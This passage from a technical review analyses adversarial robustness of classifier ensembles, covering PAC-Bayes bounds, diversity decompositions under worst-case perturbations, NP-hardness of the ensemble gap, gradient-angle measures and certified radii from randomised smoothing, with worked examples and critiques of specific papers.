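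For the two linear members from the first section, a bound based on perturbations made against f₁ alone could correctly guarantee a low loss under those perturbations, but it wouldn't cover an attacker who sees both members and raises both coordinates.

Adversarial training repeats the attack as the ensemble changes. This may make the ensemble more robust, but it doesn't fix the proof, because the perturbed examples at the end of training still depend on the trainer's choice of Q.

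### Bounds for randomly drawn perturbations

*A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness* (Viallard, Vidot and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem by replacing the worst perturbation with random ones. It studies weighted majority votes with two classes. The perturbations are drawn from a distribution that can depend on the example but not on Q. The averaged adversarial risk is the probability that the vote misclassifies an example under one random perturbation, and the averaged-max adversarial risk is the probability that it does so under at least one of k random perturbations.

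Both risks can be far below the adversarial loss. If 1% of the possible draws fool the vote at every input, the averaged risk is 0.01 and the averaged-max risk for k = 100 is about 0.63, while the adversarial loss is 1. Viallard and colleagues prove that the adversarial loss exceeds the averaged risk by at most the total variation distance between the randomly perturbed inputs and the worst-case inputs. This distance is 0 if the two distributions coincide and 1 if they don't overlap. Computing it would require the worst perturbations, which depend on Q.

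For the averaged risk, they first bound the members' average loss on new perturbed inputs. It is at most the average loss on the perturbed training inputs plus

√[ (KL(Q‖P) + ln((n + 1)/η)) / (2n) ].

The vote's risk is at most twice the members' average loss. Because the proof considers each member separately, the divergence term appears only once and the bound doesn't subtract a diversity term. Drawing more perturbations per example doesn't shrink the square-root term, because many versions of one image provide little information about other images.

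The averaged-max risk is harder to bound because the worst of the k perturbations depends on the whole vote. Viallard and colleagues instead evaluate each member on its own worst perturbation, which can only increase the average loss. A second, looser bound uses the perturbation that is worst for the vote and adds a penalty that grows when different perturbations cause errors in different members.

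Suppose an ensemble has two equally weighted members, and two perturbations each fool a different member. Either perturbation gives an average member loss of 0.5, but if each member faces its own worst perturbation, the average is 1. In the second version, the penalty is 0.5, which also brings the total to 1. Here disagreement about which perturbation is harmful makes the bound worse, whereas diversity lowers the bound of Ortega and colleagues. This doesn't mean that such disagreement weakens a defence, because the penalty accounts for each member facing a different perturbation, which a real attacker can't arrange.

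Viallard and colleagues tested their bounds on votes of decision trees for six two-class image tasks. They used about 7,000 examples to learn the trees and the prior, and another 5,000 to choose the weights. To generate the test perturbations, they attacked the vote weighted by the prior and added small random noise 100 times, so the attack did not depend on the final weights. The results below are for handwritten ones and sevens, with perturbations based on PGD attacks of Euclidean radius 1.

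| Perturbations in training | Averaged risk | Bound | Averaged-max risk | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.263 | 0.577 | 0.325 | 0.801 |
| Uniform noise | 0.151 | 0.355 | 0.190 | 0.531 |
| PGD with added noise | 0.021 | 0.065 | 0.025 | 0.143 |

The bounds in the table are all below 1, but they are for trees whose outputs were rounded to −1 or 1. Without rounding, the last bound rose from 0.143 to 1.389, almost entirely because of the penalty for members fooled by different perturbations.

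Viallard and colleagues also report that the error rate under ordinary PGD attacks stayed below the bounds, and they regard this as a guarantee for the usual adversarial loss. Their theorems don't support this, because a bound on the averaged risk does not limit the larger adversarial loss. PGD may also miss the worst perturbations. With no defence, the vote misclassified 24.5% of the test images under PGD, less than the averaged risk of 26.3%, so either PGD missed harmful perturbations or the added noise pushed some perturbations outside the allowed radius.

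As future work, they suggest bounds that take diversity into account, including bounds based on pairs of members. One such bound follows from the argument behind Theorem 6. A pair counts as failing if some single perturbation in the region fools both members. Whether a pair fails depends only on the pair and the example, not on Q, so the proof also works for an adaptive attacker. Suppose an attacker can fool each of 20 equally weighted members, but never two with the same perturbation. Then only the pairs that contain the same member twice fail. These are 1/20 of all pairs, so the bound is 4/20 = 0.2 plus the complexity term. Giving each member its own worst perturbation would yield an average loss of 1 and a bound of at least 2. The pair bound is still pessimistic, since the vote never fails in this case, and getting 0.2 requires proof that no perturbation fools two different members.

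### Bounds for the worst perturbation

A single network's adversarial loss depends only on the network's parameters and the example, because its definition includes the maximum over the perturbation region. PAC-Bayes proofs can therefore apply to this loss, even though the attacker responds to the network. In 2019 Farnia and colleagues used a PAC-Bayes argument to bound the adversarial loss for particular networks and attacks.

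The proofs rely on the margin, the gap between the score of the true class and the highest other score. They add random noise to the network's parameters, small enough that with probability at least 1/2 every output changes by less than γ/4, where γ is a chosen margin. A bound for the noisy networks then carries over to the original network. If the outputs change little at every point of the perturbation region, the smallest margin in the region also changes little, so the argument also covers an attacker who picks the worst point.

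*PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization* gives a bound that is considerably tighter than earlier ones, doesn't need their additional assumptions, and is in line with bounds for clean data. The earlier bounds had extra terms under attack, which the paper attributes to how the bounds were proved, so those terms don't explain why networks generalise worse under attack.

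*PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization for Message Passing Graph Neural Networks* (2026) extends this line of work to networks that classify graphs, replacing each graph with its worst admissible perturbation. *S2O* (2026) uses bounds of this kind to improve the adversarial training of single networks.

These bounds depend on the worst-case loss on the training data, so using the loss that PGD finds can make the computed bound too small. Attacks also raise the training loss, which often makes the bounds uninformative, according to the workshop paper *Computing non-vacuous PAC-Bayes generalization bounds for Models under Adversarial Corruptions*. That paper combines PAC-Bayes with smoothing, which averages a model's predictions over random noise in the input. The averaged predictions change only gradually as the input changes, so one can prove that small perturbations don't change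 the predicted class. The paper reports informative bounds for image networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 under perturbations of limited Euclidean length. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Risk in Stochastic Neural Networks* (Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues, 2024) uses the same combination to extend guarantees from individual inputs to unseen data.

*Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) studies weighted sets of linear models. Weights chosen to account for the attack consistently gave more robust predictions than the standard Bayesian weights, and with some priors they also did better on clean data. The paper acknowledges that its bounds "may appear conservative" but describes them as the first rigorous PAC-Bayes bounds for adversarial robustness. That claim is too broad, given earlier results by Viallard and colleagues for random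 perturbations and by Mustafa and colleagues for smoothed networks.

Most of this later work concerns a single network or random variation in one network's parameters. The linear regression paper averages over many models, but they all belong to one simple family. None of this work establishes how much an ensemble gains under attack when its separately trained members disagree.

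## What changes when the attacker chooses the worst perturbation

Krogh and Vedelsby's identity holds at every input, including a perturbed one, but an attacker picks different perturbations for different models. The average member adversarial loss is the mean of the members' losses, each measured at the perturbation that is worst for that member, while the ensemble's adversarial loss is measured at the single perturbation that is worst for the combined output. The identity compares losses at one shared input, so it does not directly give the gap between these two losses.

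### The two parts of the gap

For an input x, let δ* be the perturbation that raises the ensemble's squared loss the most. At x + δ*, the identity gives

ensemble adversarial loss = average member loss at δ* − prediction diversity at δ*.

No member can have a higher loss at δ* than at its own worst point. The average member loss at δ* is therefore at most the average member adversarial loss, and the shortfall is loss that the members are spared because the attacker had to settle on one perturbation. Rearranging gives

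average member adversarial loss − ensemble adversarial loss = prediction diversity at δ* + spared loss.

Neither part can be negative, so under attack the ensemble's loss never exceeds the average loss of its members. The same holds for cross-entropy, whether the combiner averages logits or probabilities, because the ensemble's loss at δ* is still at most the members' average loss at δ*.

In the example with two linear members, 2x₁ − x₂ and −x₁ + 2x₂, the attacker can raise each member's loss at the input (1, 1) to 0.09, but the ensemble's loss only to 0.01. One worst perturbation for the ensemble moves the input to (1.1, 1.1), where both members output 1.1. Because the members agree there, the whole gap of 0.08 between their worst-case loss and the ensemble's is spared loss.

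The gap can also consist entirely of disagreement. Suppose the label is 1, two members output 0.9 and 0.5, and the same perturbation is worst for both, lowering each output by 0.1. The members' squared losses become 0.04 and 0.36, with a mean of 0.20, and the ensemble's loss becomes 0.16. Both members incur their worst-case loss, so the whole gap of 0.04 comes from the diversity of the outputs 0.8 and 0.4.

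This equation uses the diversity at δ*, which can differ greatly from the diversity on the clean input. Diversity at δ* also depends on the label, because the label determines which perturbation is worst. Krogh and Vedelsby's method of estimating diversity from unlabelled data therefore does not work here.

### Majority votes and randomly drawn members

For a majority vote with 0/1 loss, the gap can be negative. Suppose one perturbation fools two of three members and no perturbation fools the third. The members' average adversarial loss is 2/3, but the vote's adversarial loss is 1.

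Drawing one member at random for each prediction avoids this problem. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) studies such ensembles against an attacker who knows all the members and their probabilities but not which one the defender will draw. At any fixed point, the expected loss of a random draw is the average member loss, so the disagreement part is zero and the gap is exactly the spared loss.

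The matching penny gap at an input is the share of members that the attacker can fool individually minus the largest share that a single perturbation fools. It is named after a game in which a player with a predictable choice loses. In the earlier case, the attacker can fool each of the 20 members, but only one at a time, so the gap is 1 − 1/20 = 0.95 and a randomly drawn member has an adversarial loss of 0.05.

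Drawing a member at random gives a lower expected adversarial loss than the best single member exactly when the expected matching penny gap exceeds the difference between the members' average adversarial loss and the best member's. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give an example with four data points in which no linear classifier has an adversarial loss below 1/3, but choosing between two such classifiers with equal probability gives 1/4. They also prove that, with two classes, for any random draw there is a weighted vote with a suitable threshold that does at least as well. The random draw is still useful for theory because it isolates the benefit of members that fail at different points.

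### Why the gap is hard to compute

Guo and colleagues define the diversity of an ensemble under attack as the whole gap. In Theorem 3.1, they state that computing this diversity exactly is NP-hard for squared loss, even for two networks built from ReLU units, which output max(0, z) for an input z. Most computer scientists believe that no efficient algorithm exists for any NP-hard problem.

The proof turns one of those problems, 3-SAT, into the calculation of a gap. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. The construction is easiest to follow for the max norm with ε at most 1:

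1. The clean input is all zeros and the label is −1. Each variable has one input coordinate, where +ε stands for true and −ε for false. A negated variable has the opposite value.
2. A network g takes the largest value in each clause and outputs the smallest of these results. ReLU units can do this, since max(a, b) = max(a − b, 0) + b. If some assignment satisfies the formula, the attacker can write it into the coordinates, and g reaches ε. If none does, every perturbation leaves some clause without a positive value, so g never exceeds 0.
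3. An extra coordinate z, limited to the range from −ε to ε, turns g into two members, f₁ = min(g, z) and f₂ = min(g, −z). By choosing z, the attacker can raise either member to ε if the formula is satisfiable, but can't raise both at once.

The mean of the two members is at most (z − z)/2 = 0, so the ensemble's adversarial loss is (0 + 1)² = 1 for every formula. The average member adversarial loss is (1 + ε)² if the formula is satisfiable and 1 if it is not. Anyone who could compute the gap could therefore solve 3-SAT. For other norms, the values that represent true and false must be smaller, so that changing every coordinate at once stays within the perturbation region.

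This construction proves a stronger result than the theorem. With ε = 0.1, the gap is 0.21 for a satisfiable formula and 0 for an unsatisfiable one, so even deciding whether the ensemble has any advantage over its average member is NP-hard.

The networks in this proof get deeper as the formula gets longer, but finding a worst case is hard even with one hidden layer. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) prove that approximating the maximum output of such a ReLU network within any constant factor is NP-hard. One exact method checks every region of input space in which the network is linear. With n hidden units in a single layer and a fixed number of inputs d, the number of regions can grow like n^d. With 100 units and 10 inputs, there can be about 2 × 10¹³ regions. Froese and colleagues show that, under a standard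 assumption, no method is much faster in the worst case.

NP-hardness concerns the worst networks one could construct, so trained networks might be easier to check. In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) asks whether the hard cases depend on finely tuned weights. He adds small random noise to every weight and proves, under another standard assumption, that no exact method can then efficiently check a limit on the output, on average, for every starting network. He doesn't claim that trained networks are usually hard to check.

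### A first-order decomposition for squared loss

Guo and colleagues get around the hardness by approximating each member as linear near the input:

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)·δ,

where ∇f(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the input. If the region contains all perturbations of ℓp length at most ε, the attacker can shift this linear output by at most ε‖∇f(x)‖_q in either direction, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. As *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) explains, the Euclidean norm is paired with itself, while the max norm is paired with the sum of absolute values. The attacker shifts the output away from the label, so the adversarial loss is

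(|f(x) − y| + ε‖∇f(x)‖_q)².

This formula is exact for a linear model, and *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) uses it to rewrite adversarial training as an ordinary minimisation problem without an attacker.

Write a_j for the size of member j's clean error, |f_j(x) − y|, and g_j for the norm of its gradient. Write ā and ḡ for the clean error of the ensemble and the norm of the ensemble's gradient. These are not the means of the a_j and g_j, because errors of opposite sign and gradients in different directions partly cancel. Expanding the squares for the members and for the ensemble and subtracting gives Theorem 3.2 of Guo and colleagues:

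average member adversarial loss − ensemble adversarial loss = prediction diversity + cross diversity + gradient diversity,

where

- prediction diversity is the mean of a_j² minus ā², which by the Krogh-Vedelsby identity equals the spread of the clean outputs
- cross diversity is 2ε times the difference between the mean of a_j·g_j and ā·ḡ
- gradient diversity is ε² times the difference between the mean of g_j² and ḡ².

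Gradient diversity can't be negative, because the norm of the mean gradient never exceeds the mean of the gradients' norms. Under Euclidean attacks, gradient diversity is ε² times the average squared distance of the members' gradients from their mean.

At the input (1, 1), the two linear members from the first section have no clean error, so their prediction diversity and cross diversity are both zero. Each member's gradient has norm 3 and the ensemble's has norm 1, so the gradient diversity is 0.01 · (9 − 1) = 0.08, the same gap as before.

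The radius ε determines which term matters most. Suppose two linear members have the same gradients as in that example but output 0.9 and 0.5 for a label of 1. Under max-norm attacks, the terms are:

| Radius ε | Prediction diversity | Cross diversity | Gradient diversity | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.012 | 0.0008 | 0.0528 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 1.2 | 8 | 9.24 |

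Prediction diversity makes up most of the gap at the smallest radius and gradient diversity at the largest. For real networks, the formula is least reliable at large radii, because the linear approximation usually gets worse further from the input.

Doubling every member's gradient quadruples gradient diversity but also makes every member more sensitive to attack, so a large gradient diversity is not good in itself. At the input (1, 1), doubling the two members' gradients while keeping their clean outputs the same would increase the gap from 0.08 to 0.32 and the ensemble's adversarial loss from 0.01 to 0.04.

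### When cross diversity is negative

Cross diversity can cancel the other two terms. Suppose one member has a clean error of 2 and a gradient of zero, so it is wrong but the attacker can't move it. The other has no clean error but a gradient of norm 2. If the attacker pushes the second member's output in the direction of the first member's error, the terms are as follows:

- The ensemble's clean error is 1, so the prediction diversity is (4 + 0)/2 − 1 = 1.
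- The ensemble's gradient has norm 1, so the gradient diversity is ε²(2 − 1) = ε².
- The product of error and gradient norm is zero for both members and 1 for the ensemble, so the cross diversity is −2ε.

The gap is 1 − 2ε + ε² = (1 − ε)². At ε = 1 it is zero, even though prediction diversity and gradient diversity are both 1. The attacker has raised the accurate member's error to match the other's, so both members and the ensemble have a loss of 4.

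This example also shows that the clean identity cannot be extended to adversarial loss by simply subtracting the clean diversity from the average member adversarial loss. At ε = 1, that would give an upper bound of 4 − 1 = 3, but the ensemble's adversarial loss is 4. Subtracting the diversity at δ* instead gives a valid bound of 4, because the members agree there and the diversity is zero.

Cross diversity is negative only if the members with larger clean errors tend to have smaller gradients. If errors and gradient norms are uncorrelated across members, it can't be negative, because the ensemble's error and gradient norm are at most the members' averages. The clean measures of diversity can therefore overstate how much diversity helps under attack when an ensemble mixes accurate but fragile members with inaccurate but stable ones.

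### Why the angle between gradients is not enough

Several earlier defences measured diversity by the angles between the members' gradients. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (2019) introduced one such defence, GAL, which trains members to have loss gradients that are as misaligned as possible. The usual measure is the average cosine between the gradients of each pair of members, where a lower value means more diversity.

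For two members under Euclidean attacks, gradient diversity is

(ε²/4) · (‖∇f₁‖² + ‖∇f₂‖² − 2‖∇f₁‖‖∇f₂‖ cos θ),

where θ is the angle between the gradients. Lowering the cosine does raise it, but the lengths of the gradients matter as well. Guo and colleagues construct two ensembles that have the same cosine and the same average member adversarial loss but different ensemble losses. The input is (1, 0), the label is 1 and the attack has a Euclidean radius of 2.

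- One ensemble consists of x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − 3x₂. Both members are exactly right on the clean input, and their adversarial losses are 8 and 40, with a mean of 24. The ensemble is x₁ − x₂, with an adversarial loss of 8.
- The other consists of a·b·x₁ + b·x₂ and a·b·x₁ − b·x₂, with a = (√5 − 1)/2 and b ≈ 1.987. Both members output about 1.23 on the clean input and have an adversarial loss of 24. The ensemble is a·b·x₁, with an adversarial loss of about 7.2.

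The cosine is −1/√5, or about −0.45, in both ensembles. Guo and colleagues use the example to show that gradient norms matter, but it also shows that the ensemble with more gradient diversity can have the higher loss. Prediction diversity is zero in both. The ensemble with the lower loss has slightly less gradient diversity, about 15.8 compared with 16, and its advantage comes from a cross diversity of about 1.

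These members have equal cosines between the gradients of their outputs, but GAL uses the gradients of their losses. For squared loss, the loss gradient is 2(f − y)∇f, which is zero for both members of the first ensemble, so the angle that GAL measures is undefined. Guo and colleagues also give a pair of ensembles for cross-entropy, in which the average member adversarial losses are again equal and the ensemble losses are about 2.50 and 2.37. In this pair, the loss gradients of all members have the same sign relative to their output gradients, so the cosines are equal by either definition and the objection applies to GAL's measure too.

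### The version for cross-entropy

For two classes and members that output logits, Guo and colleagues prove a separate decomposition, also with a linear approximation. The attacker now lowers the logit of the true class as far as possible, which is by ε‖∇f‖_q. Let P be the probability that the attacked ensemble still gives the true class. Theorem 3.4 then splits the gap into two terms:

- Gradient diversity is ε(1 − P) times the difference between the mean of the members' gradient norms and the norm of the ensemble's gradient.
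- Cross diversity is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence of the members' attacked probabilities from the ensemble's, with each model at its own worst perturbation.

Prediction diversity has no separate term because the divergence already includes it. At ε = 0, gradient diversity vanishes and cross diversity becomes Wood and colleagues' measure for averaged logits. Unlike the term of the same name for squared loss, this cross diversity can't be negative.

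For the two members that give the true class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the gap between average member loss and ensemble loss is 0.112 without an attack. If their logits have gradients (2, −1) and (−1, 2), then under a max-norm attack with ε = 0.1 the average member adversarial loss is 0.497 and the ensemble's is 0.314, a gap of 0.183. Gradient diversity contributes about 0.054 of this gap and cross diversity about 0.130.

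The factor 1 − P makes gradient diversity small when the ensemble remains confidently right under attack. This factor is largest when the attack succeeds. Guo and colleagues base a training method, AdvEOAP, on an extension of this decomposition to several classes.

### Measurements with one to twelve networks

Guo and colleagues measured the terms on two classes of CIFAR-10. They trained small convolutional networks independently, combined one to twelve of them, and attacked them with PGD. The attack radius was 8/255 in the max norm and 128/255 in the Euclidean norm, for pixel values between 0 and 1.

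As Guo and colleagues added networks, the members' average adversarial loss stayed roughly constant, while the ensemble's fell and every type of diversity rose. For squared loss, gradient and cross diversity were generally larger than prediction diversity, so at these radii a measure based only on clean outputs would miss most of the calculated gap. The average cosine hardly changed as the ensemble's loss fell, which they take as further evidence that the cosine is not enough.

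The evidence from the cosine is weaker than it looks, because the experiment varied only the number of networks, m. When the members come from the same training procedure, the expected cosine between two of them doesn't depend on m, but expected prediction diversity grows in proportion to 1 − 1/m, from half of the members' variance with two networks to 92% of it with twelve. We would therefore expect a constant cosine and a falling loss from adding such members. The experiment doesn't show how well either measure ranks ensembles of the same size, although the counterexample shows that the cosine can fail at this.

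On the plots for cross-entropy and Euclidean attacks, the members' average adversarial loss and the ensemble's adversarial loss both lie between about 3.3 and 3.7. Combining the networks lowered the loss somewhat, but the ensemble of twelve still did far worse under attack than a model that gave both classes a probability of 0.5 for every image, which would have a loss of 0.69.

Guo and colleagues plot the losses and the diversity terms separately and don't report whether the terms add up to the measured gap. Checking this would have been a useful but imperfect test of the linear approximation. PGD gives only a lower bound on each adversarial loss, so the measured difference between two losses may be too large or too small. If PGD gets closer to the true worst case for single members than for the ensemble, the measured gap overstates the benefit of combining the members.

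### What the linear approximation leaves out

A gradient describes a network only in the immediate neighbourhood of the input. ReLU networks consist of linear pieces, and a perturbation can easily cross from a flat piece to a steep one. Consider two members with a single input,

f₁(x) = max(0, 10(x − 0.05)) and f₂(x) = max(0, 10(−x − 0.05)),

at x = 0 with label 0 and ε = 0.1. Both outputs and both gradients are zero there, so all three terms of the decomposition are zero and the predicted adversarial loss is zero as well. In fact, the attacker can raise either member's output to 0.5 by moving in opposite directions. The average member adversarial loss is 0.25, the ensemble's is 0.0625, and the gap is 0.1875.

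The exact split at δ* still holds. If the attacker moves the input to 0.1, the members output 0.5 and 0, so the diversity there is 0.0625. The average member loss at that point is 0.125, which is 0.125 below the average of the members' own worst-case losses. The diversity and this difference add up to the full gap of 0.1875.

The approximation can also overestimate the adversarial loss. If an output rises steeply near the input and then levels off, the formula gives a much higher loss than any attack can cause. The decomposition is therefore an estimate, not an upper or lower bound on the loss.

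A second-order approximation would include curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes. Guo and colleagues find that, for Euclidean attacks, the worst perturbation then solves a known optimisation problem, the trust region subproblem. Algorithms can solve it numerically, but the solution depends on the roots of a high-degree polynomial, so there is no general closed formula to split into diversity terms. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Ensemble Adversarial Defense via Integration of Multiple Dispersed Low Curvature Models*, argue that the spread of first-order gradients correlates only loosely with robustness, and they train members to have low curvature as well.

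Bounding the error of the linear approximation also bounds the adversarial loss. If the linear formula for a model's output is off by at most c anywhere in the perturbation region, the square root of the model's adversarial squared loss is also off by at most c. For example, a predicted loss of 0.16 with c = 0.05 means a true loss between 0.35² ≈ 0.12 and 0.45² ≈ 0.20. The width of that range, 0.08, is larger than many of the diversity terms in the examples above, so the bound is useful only if the ensemble members are very close to linear throughout the region.

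## Bounds based on gradients, margins and shared errors

Some robustness proofs use the directions of the members' gradients, the confidence of their predictions, or how often members fail on the same input, instead of splitting the ensemble loss. Most of these quantities are easier to measure than the worst-case gap, but the proofs require extra assumptions, often about how the members behave away from the clean input.

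### Directions that harm every member

*Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks* (Adam and Speciel, 2020) proposes a "diversity condition" that no perturbation of any clean input lowers every member's confidence in the true class. Adam and Speciel assume that each member is roughly linear near the input, so a small perturbation v lowers member i's confidence exactly when v·g_i < 0, where g_i is the gradient of that confidence.

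Adam and Speciel measure how far an ensemble is from meeting the condition by calculating the share of directions that harm every member. For a single model, the share is one half. For two members whose gradients form an angle θ, it is (180° − θ)/360°, which gives a half for identical gradients, a quarter for orthogonal ones and zero for opposite ones. For m orthogonal gradients, the share is 1/2^m, and they expect roughly this value for independently trained networks.

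Orthogonal gradients therefore don't meet the condition, and the remaining directions are easy to find. If the m gradients all have length 1, the attacker can choose

v = −ε(g₁ + … + g_m)/√m.

This perturbation has Euclidean length ε and lowers every member's confidence by ε/√m. The mean of the gradients has length 1/√m, so no perturbation of length ε can lower the ensemble's mean confidence by more than ε/√m. An attack of the same length on a single member could lower that member's confidence by ε.

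| Members | Share of directions that harm all | Largest drop in mean confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | ε |
| 2 | 25% | 0.71ε |
| 4 | 6.3% | 0.50ε |
| 8 | 0.4% | 0.35ε |
| 16 | 0.0015% | 0.25ε |

The share of directions that are harmful falls much faster than the harm done by the most harmful one. An attacker who follows the ensemble's gradient finds that direction directly, so the rarity of harmful directions protects only against random perturbations.

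By a standard result in linear algebra, the diversity condition holds at an input exactly when some weighted average of the gradients, with non-negative weights, is zero. This can't happen if the gradients are linearly independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others. That is normally the case for a handful of networks that classify images with thousands of pixels. Adam and Speciel assume linear independence in most of their calculations and call it "not a costly assumption", but their diversity condition always fails under it.

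The mean gradient can still be much shorter than it would be if the gradients were orthogonal. If every pair of unit gradients has cosine s, the mean has length √[(1 + (m − 1)s)/m]. For eight members, lowering the cosine from 0 to its minimum of −1/7 shortens the mean gradient from 0.35 to 0. This counts against Adam and Speciel's argument that training a large ensemble for the lowest possible cosines amounts to asking for orthogonal gradients, which independent training would provide anyway. A positive cosine also matters, because at s = 0.2 the length never falls below about 0.45, however many members the ensemble has.

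All of this applies to Euclidean attacks. Under the max norm, orthogonal gradients may give no protection. Suppose one member's confidence has gradient (1, 0) and another's has gradient (0, 1). An attacker who can change each coordinate by ε can lower both confidences by ε at once, which is as much as they could lower either one by attacking that member alone.

Even an ensemble that meets the condition can fail. If two of three members have the same gradient and the third has the opposite one, no direction harms all three, but an attacker can fool the matching two and change the majority vote. Adam and Speciel count an attack as successful only if all members output the same wrong class, which is much harder than changing the combined prediction. They also warn against reading their measure in isolation. Three ordinary networks should score about 1/8 and three copies of one adversarially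 trained network 1/2, yet the copies may well be more robust. A useless ensemble in which each member always outputs a different fixed class gets a perfect score of 0.

### Transfer from one member to another

An attacker who has access to only one ensemble member has a harder task than one who can use the sum of all the members' gradients. For linear classifiers, *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* calculates exactly how an attack on one classifier affects another (Theorem 5.1). The worst Euclidean perturbation of length ε against a classifier with weights w₁ lowers the score that a second classifier, with weights w₂, gives to the true class by ε‖w₂‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between the weights. The perturbation leaves this score unchanged if the weights are orthogonal and raises it if the angle is obtuse.

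Neural networks also need a limit on curvature. A function is β-smooth if its gradient changes by at most β times the distance moved. Let g₁ and g₂ now be the gradients of two members' losses, both of length g, and suppose that both losses are β-smooth. A perturbation v of length at most ε then raises member i's loss by at most g_i·v + βε²/2. Averaging this over the two members shows that no perturbation can raise both losses by more than

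εg√[(1 + cos θ)/2] + βε²/2.

In the other direction, a perturbation of length ε along g₁ raises the second member's loss by at least εg cos θ − βε²/2.

When g = 1, ε = 0.5 and β = 1, no perturbation raises both losses by more than about 0.48 if the gradients are orthogonal, or by more than 0.125 if they are opposite. If the cosine between the gradients is 0.8, a perturbation made against the first member raises the second member's loss by at least 0.275. The angle is informative only when the members are smooth, because with β = 8 the curvature term alone is 1, and the bound allows both losses to rise by 1 even when the gradients are opposite.

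The theory behind TRS, one of the defences from the first section, uses gradient similarity and smoothness to bound transferability from above and below. According to Deng and Mu, TRS training uses the cosines between the members' loss gradients as its diversity term and penalises the gradients' lengths to make the members smoother. A penalty at the training examples doesn't guarantee any particular β across the whole perturbation region, so applying such a bound to a trained ensemble requires checking β separately.

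Another result from the theory behind TRS limits how diverse accurate ensemble members can be. Two accurate models rarely disagree on perturbed inputs that are distributed much like clean ones. If each model's error rate on clean inputs is at most a, the two disagree on at most a fraction 2a of them, because at least one is wrong wherever they disagree. If the distribution of perturbed inputs is within total variation distance t of the clean distribution, the disagreement rate on perturbed inputs is at most 2a + t.

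For two models with 5% clean error and t = 0.1, this limits disagreement to 20%. But if the distance also covers the labels, the same reasoning limits each model's error on the perturbed inputs to a + t, or 15%. If an attack fools such a model on half of all inputs, t must be at least 0.45, which raises the limit on disagreement to at least 55%. The result therefore restricts diversity mainly under weak attacks, because strong attacks move the inputs far from the clean distribution, where accurate models can disagree.

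### Conditions for a certified radius

A robustness certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a given radius changes a model's prediction at a given input. In *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2021) investigate what an ensemble needs for such a guarantee, partly because averaging networks had helped little in their experiments. On CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean radius of 1.5, they could certify correct predictions on 21.9% of images for a single network and 24.2% for an average of three.

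Their Theorem 1 concerns ensembles that average class probabilities, with or without weights. A member's margin against a wrong class is the probability that it gives the true class minus the probability that it gives the wrong one. Let M be the mean margin of the members at the clean input and G the length of the mean of the margins' gradients. If the ensemble classifies the clean input correctly and every member's class probabilities are β-smooth, then:

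- The ensemble is robust within Euclidean radius ε if G ≤ M/ε − βε for every wrong class.
- The ensemble can be robust within that radius only if G ≤ M/ε + βε for every wrong class.

Both conditions come from a linear approximation whose error is bounded. A perturbation of length ε can lower the mean margin by about εG. A margin is the difference of two β-smooth probabilities, so curvature changes this drop by at most βε². If M − εG − βε² is not negative, the true class stays ahead. If M − εG + βε² is negative, moving against the mean gradient makes the wrong class overtake it.

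Suppose each of four members gives the true class a probability of 0.6 in a two-class problem, so every margin is 0.2. Let each margin's gradient have length 1.5, with β = 1 and ε = 0.2. By the theorem, a model is robust if G is at most 0.8 and not robust if G is above 1.2. A single member has G = 1.5, so some perturbation within the radius fools it. If the four gradients are orthogonal, the ensemble has G = 0.75. Orthogonal gradients do not meet Adam and Speciel's condition, but they cancel enough to make the ensemble robust at this radius.

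At ε = 0.4, the two thresholds become 0.1 and 0.9, so the theorem no longer determines whether this ensemble is robust. The gap between the thresholds, 2βε, grows with the radius. Beyond a radius of √(M/β), about 0.45 here, the first condition can't hold even if the gradients cancel completely.

The theorem's sufficient and necessary conditions for certified robustness are different inequalities, and diversity enters both only through the length of the mean gradient. Yang and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they summarise it as proof that diversified gradients and large margins are sufficient and necessary. Identical members with short gradients also satisfy the sufficient condition, since G can be made small either by diversifying the members or by training each one to be less sensitive.

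### Where the smoothness comes from

Ordinary networks don't have a useful value of β, so Yang and colleagues obtain one through randomised smoothing, which averages over input noise, as some PAC-Bayes bounds also do. They smooth the combined ensemble by adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to its input and choosing the class it predicts most often.

For any output between 0 and 1, the gradient of the Gaussian average changes at a rate of at most about 0.48/σ². More noise therefore gives a smaller β, but makes the images harder to classify.

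Smoothing has a certificate of its own, which Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019. If the model predicts class A with probability p under the noise, and p is above one half, the smoothed prediction stays the same within a Euclidean radius of

σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.64 for p = 0.9 and 1.16 for p = 0.99. Using the smoothness bound of 0.48/σ², the sufficient condition in Theorem 1 could never certify a radius above about 0.72 at this noise level. The theorem is therefore more useful as a guide to training than as a certificate. Yang and colleagues use it in this way: their training method, DRT, rewards large margins and mean gradients that cancel, and the smoothing certificate then supplies the radius.

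*CEAR* (Sadig, Maleki and colleagues, 2026) extends the method but not the theory. Its Corollary 1 applies the smoothing certificate to an ensemble. The single-network proof carries over because the certificate depends only on how often the classifier outputs each class under noise. The certificate covers only the smoothed ensemble and contains no condition on gradients, margins or diversity. For a given noise level σ, an ensemble can increase the certified radius only by raising p, the probability that it outputs the most likely class under noise. With σ = 0.5, raising p from 0.9 to 0.95 increases the radius from 0.64 to 0.82.

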